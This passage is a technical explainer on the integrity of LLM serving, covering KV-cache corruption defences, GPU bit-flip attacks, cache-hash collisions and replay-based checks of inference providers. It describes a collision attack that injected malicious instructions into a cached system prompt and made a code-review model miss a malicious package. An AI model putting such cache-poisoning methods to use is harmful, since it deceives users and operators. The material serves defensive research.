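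vLLM needed a new record because its default mode for the models in the study keeps the block table only in GPU memory, leaving nothing to compare it with. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both patches rejected the altered entries and let normal requests finish. The comparison slows the engine down, but the researchers don't give a figure.

As with the hash check, there may still be a short gap between the comparison and the read. If an entry changes in that gap, the GPU will use the wrong block for that pass. Even if the next comparison finds the error, the newest token's keys and values may already reflect the wrong text, so the engine should discard them too.

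Wang and colleagues also suggest giving customers who don't trust one another separate engines, each with its own pool of blocks. A wrong entry could then reach only the same customer's blocks, even if the comparison failed. However, these customers could no longer share cached prompts or be served in the same batch.

### When the record itself is wrong

Each of these defences relies on a record that can also be damaged. Neither Cheong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this, but the likely results follow from how the checks work:

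| Defence | Random damage to the record alone | Record changed to agree with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Improved label in a shared store | No match, so the engine recomputes the block | The request reads incompatible data |
| KVGuard's shadow record | Usually a false alarm, or no effect | The wrong read passes |
| Assignment validation | The engine rejects a correct entry | The wrong read passes |

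Random damage therefore rarely makes an answer wrong, though it may interrupt a request. A wrong read would pass assignment validation only if one fault changed the table and another changed the record to the same wrong number. A damaged shadow record could give B permission to read block 12, but B would read that block only if its row also pointed there.

Software bugs are more of a concern because they can put the same error in both the table and the independent record. If the scheduler itself wrongly assigns block 12 to B, both will list 12, and assignment validation will pass. KVGuard's first check may still catch the mistake if another request is using block 12. If a worker loads new weights but still reports the old version number, the store will mislabel the worker's data, and every later lookup will be matched against the wrong label.

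Assignment validation should still work against an attacker who can alter only GPU memory, because the record it checks is in the host's memory. An attacker who can also write to host memory can change both consistently, since none of these records depends on a secret.

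## Attackers who can alter the cache but not the verifier

Limited attackers on a KV cache differ widely in what they can change. One may flip a few bits in GPU memory with little control over which, while another can overwrite a shared cache store at will. A stronger attacker can reach more of what the verifier relies on, so the verifier needs a stronger check:

| What the attacker can do | Weakest check that suffices | What must stay out of reach |
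|---|---|---|
| Flip a few bits without choosing freely which | Plain checksum or hash | The stored checksum |
| Send requests that collide in the cache index | Collision-resistant lookup hash | Nothing, since the function is public |
| Write anything to an external cache store | Authentication tag | The key |
| Also restore old data with its old tag | Tag with a version number, or a Merkle root | The key and the current version, or the root |

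### A few flipped bits

If an attacker can flip only one or two bits in a 2.25 MiB block, a 25-bit checksum is enough to detect the change. The block has about 18.9 million bits, which can be numbered from 1 upwards with 25 binary digits. The checksum is the exclusive or (XOR) of the numbers of all bits that are 1. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so the result is zero only if the numbers are equal. Flipping bit i XORs the checksum with i, and flipping bits i and j XORs it with i XOR j. The checksum changes in both cases, because i is at least 1 and i and j are different.

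Three flips can go undetected by this checksum. For example, flipping bits 1, 2 and 3 leaves it unchanged, because their binary numbers (01, 10 and 11) XOR to zero. Longer checksums based on the same idea, called BCH codes, catch two more flips for every 25 bits added to the checksum.

The proof also assumes that the checksum stays intact. An attacker who can alter it needs only two flips to evade detection, one in bit 1 of the block and one in the last digit of the checksum. A SHA-256 hash is much harder to correct in this way, because changing one bit of the block changes about half of the hash's 256 bits. Yamamoto and Matsuura consider collision resistance unnecessary against bit flips, which is right as long as the flips are few and the attacker can't alter the hash. Their patch keeps the hash on the CPU side, which is physically separate from GPU memory on most servers, though not on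 their test workstation.

### What deliberate memory faults have achieved

The number of flips an attacker can cause has risen quickly. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that a program could deliberately flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU. The attack caused about 16 flips per GB. Turning on ECC stopped it but slowed machine learning programs by 3–10%. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flips on the same GPU model to gain system privileges, and noted that two cloud providers rented out workstation GPUs with ECC off by default.

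*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 bit flips per GB on four workstation GPU models with ECC off. In the small part of memory tested, 387 pairs of flips were close enough together that ECC could have detected but not corrected them, and two groups of three flips could have passed ECC as valid data.

With ECC on, the attackers caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on an A6000, and each error forced a GPU reset. They also took full control of the host computer. One version of this attack used a triple bit flip that ECC failed to detect. Another used double bit flips that ECC detected, and it worked because the GPU kept using the corrupted data for a few milliseconds before it stopped.

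They tested only the A6000 with ECC on, since their cloud provider didn't offer the option for the other three models. They found no flips on the newer workstation GPUs they tried, or on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in most large data-centre models. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA advises combining ECC with hardware that restricts which host memory the GPU can access. NVIDIA expects this to block or substantially limit the takeover of the host, but Lin and colleagues report that their triple-flip attack worked with the restriction enabled.

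At the rate measured on the A6000, a 2.25 MiB block would contain about 250 bits that can flip. An attacker who could choose freely among them would easily find a combination that leaves a 25-bit checksum unchanged. Nobody has demonstrated that much control, but the possibility is a reason to prefer SHA-256 even against bit flips. An attacker who takes over the host is no longer a limited attacker, because they can, for example, rewrite the stored hash or switch off the check.

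### The dispute over the vLLM patch

Yamamoto and Matsuura sent their hash check to vLLM's maintainers on 8 April 2026. The maintainers declined it because they considered the attack "not plausible in current deployments".

A complete attack would be difficult. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, the attacker must find out that a particular block is in the cache, get it into a vulnerable part of memory, and flip a bit there. Earlier work had detected cached blocks by measuring response times. Yamamoto and Matsuura credit CacheTrap, a 2025 attack, with flipping the bit and, for short-lived caches, with part of the work of getting the block into vulnerable memory. Wang and colleagues credit it only with identifying harmful bits in cached values and separately reproducing GPUHammer's bit-flip test. The attacker also has to run programs on the GPU, whereas customers of an LLM service normally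 send only text.

Yamamoto and Matsuura want protection in place before anyone demonstrates a complete attack. They argue the damage would be hard to notice and would grow with every request. Their check is also optional, so operators who don't want it can avoid its overhead.

In September, vLLM's maintainers confirmed a vulnerability in the block table that Wang and colleagues had reported and later exploited with physical Rowhammer. This makes it harder to dismiss deliberate memory faults as implausible. But it doesn't settle the argument about the patch, because hashing the cached values wouldn't detect a changed table entry.

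The maintainers' position is reasonable for a text-only service on data-centre GPUs with HBM and ECC. It is much weaker for workstation GPUs where several customers can run their own programs. Random faults are a separate reason to want the check.

### Requests that collide in the cache index

An attacker can also make a request read the wrong block without altering any memory. If two different prompts have the same lookup hash, the engine reuses the first prompt's keys and values for the second. A checksum over the stored bytes would still match, as with other wrong reads.

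*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues) found this weakness in several engines that used fast hash functions not designed to resist deliberate collisions. The tested version of vLLM used Python's built-in hash. Finding a collision took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05, and vLLM then reused the planted block every time. In one experiment, the planted block replaced part of a shared system prompt with malicious instructions. In another, an LLM reviewing code failed to report a malicious package because the engine gave it cached values from harmless code. According to a US government vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, a change in Python 3.12 had made the hash more predictable.

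A collision-resistant hash function H, such as SHA-256, prevents this. The proof uses the chain of lookup hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, tokens of block i)

Suppose two different prompts of the same length end with the same hash. If the inputs to H differ at the last block, the attacker has found a collision. If they are equal, so are the last block's tokens and the previous hash, and the same reasoning applies one block earlier. Because the prompts differ somewhere, there must be a collision at some block. For prompts of different lengths, the argument also requires that no block's hash equals the chain's starting value.

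Finding a collision in SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, SHA-256 has been the default hash since version 0.11. When it was still optional, vLLM reported that it added 100–200 nanoseconds per token, or about 6 milliseconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens. Operators can still select a faster, non-cryptographic hash, but they then lose SHA-256's collision resistance.

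Another remedy is to mix a secret random number into the hash so that the attacker can't search for collisions offline. Wu and colleagues estimate that finding a collision by sending requests to the service would then cost about $88 million. The secret adds no computation, but all engines that share a cache need the same one.

Even a perfect hash function can't distinguish two inputs if it receives the same data for both. vLLM used to hash an image's pixel data without its dimensions. In one test, a moderation model approved a forbidden picture because vLLM reused the result for a distorted version, which had the same pixel data but different dimensions. vLLM now includes the dimensions in the hash.

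Some services also store complete answers and reuse them for similar questions. A collision-resistant hash doesn't help here, because different questions are supposed to match. Wu and colleagues planted misleading entries in such a cache, and on average 66% of test questions matched one of them. When a second LLM screened the matches, the rate fell to 27%.

### Writing to an external store

Someone who breaks into a shared cache store can replace whole blocks. In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) assumed direct access to the cache and altered the stored keys of three models by adding noise, setting keys to zero or rotating them. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell by more than 23%.

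Their theoretical analysis rests on a simple bound. Adding an error δ to a key changes its product with a query q by at most

|q·δ| ≤ ‖q‖ · ‖δ‖

A small error therefore has a limited effect on each attention score, but an attacker with write access has no reason to keep errors small. Checking for unusually large keys wouldn't catch every attack, because an attacker can rotate a key without changing its length. Hossain and colleagues also tried clearing the cache periodically, masking random entries and smoothing attention over time as light defences. In those tests, the changes to the cache were so mild that accuracy stayed at 60% even without a defence, so it remains unclear whether these defences work.

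An exact comparison would catch every such change. The verifier could, for example, keep a SHA-256 hash of each block in its own memory. A changed block would then pass only if its hash collided with the original's. The list of hashes is small because the blocks are large. A 10 TiB store holds about 4.7 million blocks of 2.25 MiB, and their hashes take up about 150 MB. However, every engine that reads from the store needs an up-to-date copy of the list.

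Leaving the hashes in the store would avoid this, but the attacker could then replace a block and compute a new hash to match. An authentication tag can safely stay in the store, because computing it requires a secret key. A small example with whole numbers modulo 101, as in Freivalds' check, shows why. Let the key consist of two random numbers, a = 7 and b = 20, and let the tag of a block m be

t = a·m + b

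A block with the value 5 gets the tag 55. An attacker who sees both numbers and wants to replace the 5 with a 6 needs the tag 62. But every possible a is consistent with 5 and 55, since each has a b that fits. The correct tag for 6 is 55 + a, so all 101 tags are equally likely, and a guess succeeds with probability 1/101. The same is true of any other replacement value.

This key is safe for only one block. If the attacker also learns that 8 has the tag 76, subtracting gives 3a = 21, so a = 7. Practical methods such as HMAC, which builds tags from a hash function, can protect many blocks with one key. Their security depends on the assumption that nobody can feasibly compute a new valid tag without the key. The tag also has to cover the block's label, or the attacker could replace block 3 with block 12 and its valid tag.

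*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks an earlier defence that only scrambled the cached data, then presents a replacement called VeilKV. VeilKV encrypts the keys and values, then computes a tag over the encrypted bytes and a label. The label includes the model, the preceding tokens, the layer and the number format. For the private part of a prompt, it also includes the owner and a nonce, a value that identifies one request and must never be reused. The encryption is for privacy, and the tag would detect tampering without it.

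In tests, VeilKV rejected all 493,640 attempts to use altered or shortened data, or to read data under the wrong model, owner or request, before the data reached the model. This is good evidence that the code checks every field it should, but it doesn't measure the tag's strength, because a random forgery would succeed far too rarely to show up in half a million attempts. In vLLM, valid requests gave exactly the same tokens and scores as without protection, although each test generated only six tokens.

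VeilKV is slow. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it took a median of 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a request's cache and 37 to 494 to restore it, depending on the prompt's length. The scrambling method took about 33 milliseconds to protect a cache and 51 to restore it. VeilKV does its cryptography on the CPU, so the data must move between GPU and CPU memory. The test also used 32-bit numbers, which take twice the usual space.

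### Restoring an old block with its old tag

A valid tag shows that someone with the key once stored these bytes under this label, but the bytes may be out of date. Suppose the shop's assistant uses an adapter, and the label contains only the adapter's name. On Monday, the engine stores a block containing the value 0.50, tagged T(label, 0.50). On Tuesday, the shop retrains the adapter because it gave wrong advice about refunds, and the engine replaces the block with one containing 0.75, tagged T(label, 0.75).

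An attacker who copied Monday's block and tag writes both back on Wednesday. The verifier computes T(label, 0.50), finds that it matches the tag and accepts the block. Customers again receive answers based on the old adapter, although the attacker never learned the key.

To prevent this, the tag can also cover a version number. Monday's tag is then T(label, 1, 0.50) and Tuesday's is T(label, 2, 0.75), and the verifier keeps the current version, 2, in its own memory. On Wednesday the verifier computes T(label, 2, 0.50), which doesn't match the restored tag. The engine never made a tag for version 2 with different contents, so the attacker would have to forge one. If the version number were in the store, the attacker could restore the old number too.

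Replay is less of a problem for prefix caches than for most stored data. The correct keys and values depend only on the tokens and the configuration, so an old block with a complete label is still correct, apart from rounding. If the shop's label had included a hash of the adapter's contents, Tuesday's block would have had a new label, and restoring Monday's block under the old one would have been harmless. Version numbers matter when the correct contents change but the label doesn't, as with a partly filled block, a block table or a list of who may read a block.

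VeilKV stores each used nonce in a database, and it rejected replayed nonces even after a restart. This works only if nobody can restore an old copy of the database. Yi and colleagues assume that trusted storage prevents such a rollback, and note that a production system would need to guarantee that protection.

Keeping a version number for every entry uses protected memory. *Checking the correctness of memories* (Blum, Evans and colleagues, 1991) introduced a model for studying how much protected memory a checker needs. The checker has a small reliable memory and forwards a user's reads and writes to a large memory that an adversary controls. For each read, it should return the value last written to that location or report an error.

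A Merkle tree makes this possible with a single protected hash, the root. At every read, the checker recomputes the root from the block and the neighbouring hashes on its path, and compares the result with the protected root. To write, it first verifies the old block in the same way, then computes the new root from the new block and the same neighbouring hashes. If an attacker restores an old block together with the entire old tree, the recomputed root is the old one, which no longer matches the protected root. A wrong block could produce the current root only if there were a collision, meaning two different inputs somewhere on the path had the same hash.

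The number of hashes per read grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* (Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa) proves that checkers with little trusted storage can't avoid this kind of overhead in general. Without cryptography, the overhead would be much higher. *Quantum Online Memory Checking* (van Dam and Yuan, 2010) cites proofs that the size of the private memory times the amount of data exchanged per request must then grow at least in proportion to the size of the whole memory.

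For KV blocks, the logarithmic overhead is small. A store with 4.7 million blocks needs 23 hashes (736 bytes) for each read of a 2.25 MiB block. Coordination is probably harder, because every write changes the root and all engines that share the store have to agree on the latest root.

These "online" checkers must detect a wrong value as soon as they read it. An "offline" checker only has to detect errors by the end of a series of operations, so it doesn't need the tree. It keeps one running hash of everything written and another of everything read, with a time attached to each entry, and compares the two after a final pass through the memory. Clarke, Gassend and colleagues added a secret key to Blum and colleagues' offline method so that it detects deliberate tampering, and each update takes only a few hash and XOR operations. An operator could use this for a nightly audit of a cache store,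 but by then customers would already have received the wrong answers.

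## Checking an operator by running the model again

The shop can't tell from hashes, tags and block records on the operator's own machines whether its answers come from the advertised 16-bit Qwen3-8B or from a 4-bit version. But Qwen3-8B's weights are public, so the shop or an auditor can run the advertised model on a separate machine and compare the results. This makes the operator only a limited attacker for this check.

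### One pass over a recorded answer

A replay check needs the prompt, the answer and the settings for picking tokens. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and answer together in a single pass, as in prefill. Attention uses no later tokens, so this pass gives the probabilities the model would have had at each position when choosing the next token. For a 120-token prompt and a 128-token answer, the operator needs one prefill pass and 127 decoding passes, while the verifier needs one pass over 248 tokens. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding.

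The verifier computes its own keys and values, so the replay also tests the operator's cache. If a wrong adapter or a misdirected read changed the answer, the trusted copy will tend to assign higher probability to different tokens. A verifier that compares only tokens will miss an error that changed none of them, but such an error did not affect that answer.

Running the model again requires access to its weights, so customers can't use this check on closed models, though the company that owns the model can replay its own traffic.

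### What exact equality requires

The simplest test would be to ask for the most probable token at each step and reject any answer that differs from the trusted copy's. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with 100 prompts on services offering Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The services' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy. The researchers attribute this to GPU rounding and differences between the services' software, which would make the test reject honest operators too.

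The operator's and checker's results can match exactly when both add the same numbers in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that repeated runs gave bit-identical results when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format and way of splitting the LLM across GPUs. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, for which the GPU added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

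Thinking Machines' fixed-order GPU programs also remove the effect of batch size. *Vosti* (2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have since adopted related modes for production use. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates tokens with the usual fast programs, then replays them in fixed-size batches and uses the replay as the reference.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) partly removes the need for identical hardware by making the order of addition depend only on the sizes of the matrices. Its linear layers gave bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier solution. Attention would need the same change before the whole model's outputs could match across GPUs.

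If the verifier's arithmetic matches the operator's, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero, and the operator can no longer disguise a small change as rounding error. But this requires the operator to use the same programs as the verifier, which a customer usually can't insist on. Most replay checks therefore need a score and a threshold.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Services usually pick tokens partly at random, so two honest runs can give different answers even without rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, removes this randomness by giving both sides the same seed, a number that determines the series of random numbers a program generates.

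For each candidate token i, the model produces a raw score ℓᵢ. vLLM and most other modern engines add random noise gᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and choose the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. This procedure picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Suppose the shop's assistant has written "You can ask for a" and the temperature is 1:

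| Next token | Raw score | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2.0 | 56% | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| replacement | 1.5 | 34% | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| voucher | 0.3 | 10% | −0.4 | −0.1 |

An honest operator returns "replacement". Suppose the 4-bit model gives "refund" a raw score of 2.3 and "replacement" 1.2. With the same noise, the totals are 2.5 and 2.3, so an operator running the 4-bit model returns "refund".

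The Token-DiFR score is the verifier's highest total minus its total for the token the operator returned. For "replacement" it is 0, and for "refund" it is 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4. When rounding on an honest operator's GPU changes the choice, the two totals are usually nearly tied, so the score stays close to 0. Without the seed, "refund" would not look suspicious, since it is the most probable token.

Many services exclude unlikely tokens before drawing. If the operator returns a token that the verifier's copy excluded, the score is infinite, so the verifier caps it to keep one token from dominating the average.

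The customer should choose the seed, because an operator who chose it after writing the answer could try many seeds and report the one that fits best.

### How many tokens a verdict needs

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest operators and the verifier, but slightly altered models often matched on more than 95%. A single token is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier has to average the scores over many tokens.

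The researchers generated answers to 2,000 prompts with three models, using honest setups and deliberately altered ones. They measured detection by the AUC, which is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than an honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also calculated a stricter version that considers only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check:

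| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | 8-bit KV cache, AUC | 8-bit KV cache, strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's headline result, detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, uses the ordinary AUC. An auditor who can tolerate only a few false alarms would need closer to 1,000 tokens. An 8-bit KV cache, which halves the memory for keys and values, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If answers average 128 tokens, that is about 8 to 40 answers.

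Such a batch can show whether the operator generally uses the 8-bit cache, but not whether it did so for any one answer. An operator who used it for only a tenth of answers would shift the average score by a tenth as much as one who used it for all of them. Since the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, the verifier would need roughly 100 times as many tokens to detect the smaller shift equally reliably.

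The results also depend on which setups count as honest. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in 16-bit format with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average score was 0.06, excluding infinite scores. In vLLM, the 4-bit model scored 0.05 and the 8-bit cache 0.02. The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model because they considered the difference too large to be noise. If a verifier had to accept both programs, the average score could not distinguish honest runs from runs with 4-bit weights.

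Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simple way to set the tolerance, which is to measure how much an 8-bit cache changes the scores and accept any difference up to that size. The verifier then doesn't have to test every honest setup, but an operator can use an 8-bit cache and still pass the check.

Averaging can also hide rare errors. The researchers simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely candidates. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score didn't separate this bug from the noise expected from an honest operator. Counting only the most extreme 0.01% of scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor therefore needs several ways of combining the scores, because a method that works well for detecting rounded weights may miss an occasional fault.

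### Recording activations

A token shows only which candidate was chosen. The activations, the lists of numbers that pass between the model's layers, change even when the chosen token stays the same. An operator who sends some activations along with the answer gives the verifier much more evidence per token.

In Activation-DiFR, the operator and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which compresses a long list of activations a into a short list f = Pa. The operator sends f, and the verifier computes its own f from the replay and measures the distance between the two. Suppose P has the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the verifier's activations are (6, 2, 4, 0), its short list is (6, 4). An honest operator whose first activation is 6.1 because of rounding sends (6.05, 4.05), which is 0.07 away from the verifier's list. An altered model with activations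 (7, 1, 4, 1) gives (6.5, 4.5), which is 0.71 away.

This kind of projection mostly preserves the distances between long lists of numbers, so a few numbers can replace the 4,096 or more in a typical model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, and 16 were enough to detect the 8-bit cache with a strict AUC of 0.998.

The operator knows P, so it could find changes to the activations that P hides. Adding 0.1 to the first activation and subtracting 0.1 from the third leaves both numbers in the example unchanged. But to exploit this, the operator would need the correct activations, and computing them requires running the full model.

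*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records only the largest activations. These come out almost the same on different machines, while small activations often result from subtracting nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the exponents of the 128 largest activations in the last layer matched 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096.

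TOPLOC saves the 128 largest activations once every 32 tokens. Storing their positions and values directly would take 768 bytes. The operator instead calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends its coefficients, which take 258 bytes in total. With only two points, the polynomial would be a straight line. If the largest activations are 20 at position 3 and 36 at position 7, the line is y = 4x + 8, and the operator sends 4 and 8. The verifier finds the largest activations in its own replay and compares their values with the line at the same positions. At positions 3 and 7, the line gives 20 and 36, which match. If the verifier's second-largest activation were at position 5 instead, the line would give 28, which would probably not match that activation's value.

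TOPLOC's check allows up to 38 mismatched exponents out of 128, plus small differences in the other digits. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention programs had at most 28 mismatches. Hidden additions to the prompt caused at least 67, and a different model at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but the researchers chose the thresholds after examining the same honest runs, which partly explains the absence of false alarms.

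TOPLOC's tests showed only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation and didn't cover compressed KV caches. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, Activation-DiFR needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC to detect an 8-bit cache equally well.

A dishonest customer may also be a problem. Ong and colleagues warn that someone could search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors and so make an honest operator fail the check.

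### A text the model could read but did not write

An activation record shows that the stated model processed a text, but not that the model generated it. An operator can have a small, cheap model generate the whole answer, then run the advertised model over it once and record the activations. The record will pass the check because the verifier will run the same model over the same text.

This cheat still saves money because a single pass over a finished text costs less than generating it token by token. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect it. Karvonen and colleagues distinguish reconstructing a text from authentically generating it.

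Token-DiFR does test the choice of token. If the small model writes "refund" where the seed and the advertised model give "replacement", the score rises. To keep the score near zero, the operator has to return almost exactly the tokens that the advertised model would have produced, which is what the customer paid for. Using both methods gives the verifier sensitive evidence about the calculation and a direct test of the tokens. An activation record is also stronger evidence if the operator must commit to it before learning which answers the verifier will check.

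Token-DiFR doesn't fully cover speculative decoding, a common and legitimate technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. To check this output, a verifier would have to know how the operator arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues outline such a check but haven't tested it.

### Tests without a shared seed

Many services don't let customers set a seed. Without one, an auditor can only test whether the answers statistically match what the advertised model would produce. A simple test averages −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability that the trusted copy gives to the operator's token. Text from an altered model tends to be slightly less likely under the trusted copy, so its average is higher.

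An operator can correct the average without correcting the model. Suppose the advertised model chooses tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected average is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.898

A different model that never chooses B, but chooses A 78.4% of the time and C 21.6%, has the same average:

0.784 × 0.511 + 0.216 × 2.303 = 0.898

In practice the operator only has to lower the temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often and offsets the effect of the 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.89 for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. The likelihood test then performed near chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

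*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions instead of averages. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then scores every answer by how highly the trusted copy ranked its tokens. If both models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of scores. Over many prompts, a cluster near the top, bottom or middle indicates a different model. This would expose the model that never chooses B. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that the test doesn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

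Other tests based only on text also struggle to detect small changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. They also tried a statistical test that compares two collections of answers, but it did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version and the rest from the original.

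### How many answers to check

Replaying every answer would add considerably to the cost of the service, so an auditor normally checks a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of all answers is bad, the auditor picks k answers independently and at random, and the replay recognises every bad one. Each audited answer is good with probability 1 − f, and all k are good with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one bad answer is therefore

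1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of bad answers | Chance of finding one with 300 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | about 3 million |

The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so 300 audits work as well for a service with a billion answers as for one with a hundred thousand. A few hundred spot checks can therefore find widespread problems, such as an operator running a smaller model to save money, but they give almost no protection against an operator who alters one particular customer's answer.

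If the replay detects a bad answer only with probability d, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ. With d = 0.5, the 95% in the table falls to 78%. When Token-DiFR is used to detect an 8-bit cache, a single answer of about 100 tokens gives a strict AUC of only 0.537. In that case d would be very small, and the auditor would do better to pool the scores across answers.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the check wrongly flags 1% of good answers, 300 audits of an honest operator have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.01%, the chance falls to 3%. An auditor should therefore require much stronger evidence before flagging a single answer, or treat a flag as a reason to investigate further.

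### Audits that the operator can recognise

The formula holds only if audited answers are as likely to be bad as any others. If the operator can recognise an audit, they can use the advertised model for that request and the cheaper one for everything else. None of the audited answers will then be bad, so no number of audits will detect the substitution.

An operator can easily recognise some audits. Cai and colleagues describe one who keeps a list of well-known test questions and sends any matching prompt to the genuine model. A prompt repeated many times also looks unusual. Zhu and colleagues therefore use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and send each only once.

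Request settings can also reveal an audit. At temperature zero the noise term disappears, so Token-DiFR works without a shared seed and anyone can use it on an open model today. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could prepare for such an audit by serving the full model only at temperature zero. The audit can still find honest mistakes.

The best protection is to choose which answers to audit after receiving them. If every ordinary request carries a seed, the shop can save all its prompts and answers and pick 300 at random at the end of the month. The operator can't know in advance which answers the shop will replay, as long as the shop's other requests look like those of customers who never check.

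### Failures without malice

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that affected Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on another set of servers occasionally made unsuitable tokens very likely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

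Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A replay compares individual tokens, so a good final answer wouldn't hide a wrong step. Activation records would have missed the compiler bug, because the model calculated its probabilities correctly and the error came in choosing a token. Token-DiFR would probably have raised the score whenever the missing token should have been chosen, as long as the verifier didn't have the same bug. Only Anthropic could have run this check, because the weights aren't public.

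The misrouting bug also shows how much the share of bad answers can vary within one service. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, as was initially the case, a random sample of 300 would have had a 91% chance of including one. On Amazon's platform, where the share peaked at 0.18%, the chance would have been 42%, and on Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%, about 0.1% at most. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so one customer could have had many bad answers while another, auditing only their own, found none.

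The question of intent is more direct with Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, because many companies sell access to it and have a reason to cut costs. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures how often the two agree on when to make a tool call (a structured request for outside software to do something) and how many of these calls follow the required format.

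Such scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the November 2025 tests, repeated runs of one version of the model on Moonshot's own service matched each other with an average F1 score of only 84%. This score accounts for both missed and unnecessary calls. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 80%. Two of the 12 outside vendors scored lower, at 70% and 51%.

The format scores suggest ordinary software problems. Moonshot's own service scored 100%, while four vendors scored between 72% and 73%. Moonshot also tested unmodified copies of vLLM and SGLang, which scored 76% and 73%. The four vendors' scores are therefore what we would expect if they had installed a standard engine and changed little.

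vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces some of these problems to their causes. In an early test, Kimi K2 on vLLM made only 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main reason was that vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. vLLM also inserted stray text into some prompts and rejected calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format. After repairs, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000 and the F1 score to 84%, the same as Moonshot's average against itself. Most of the remaining format errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks these with an extra component that vLLM lacked.

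A replay would catch the missing marker only if the verifier built the full prompt from the customer's original messages. If the verifier used the operator's list of prompt tokens, the trusted copy of the model would receive the same faulty prompt and its output would match the operator's.

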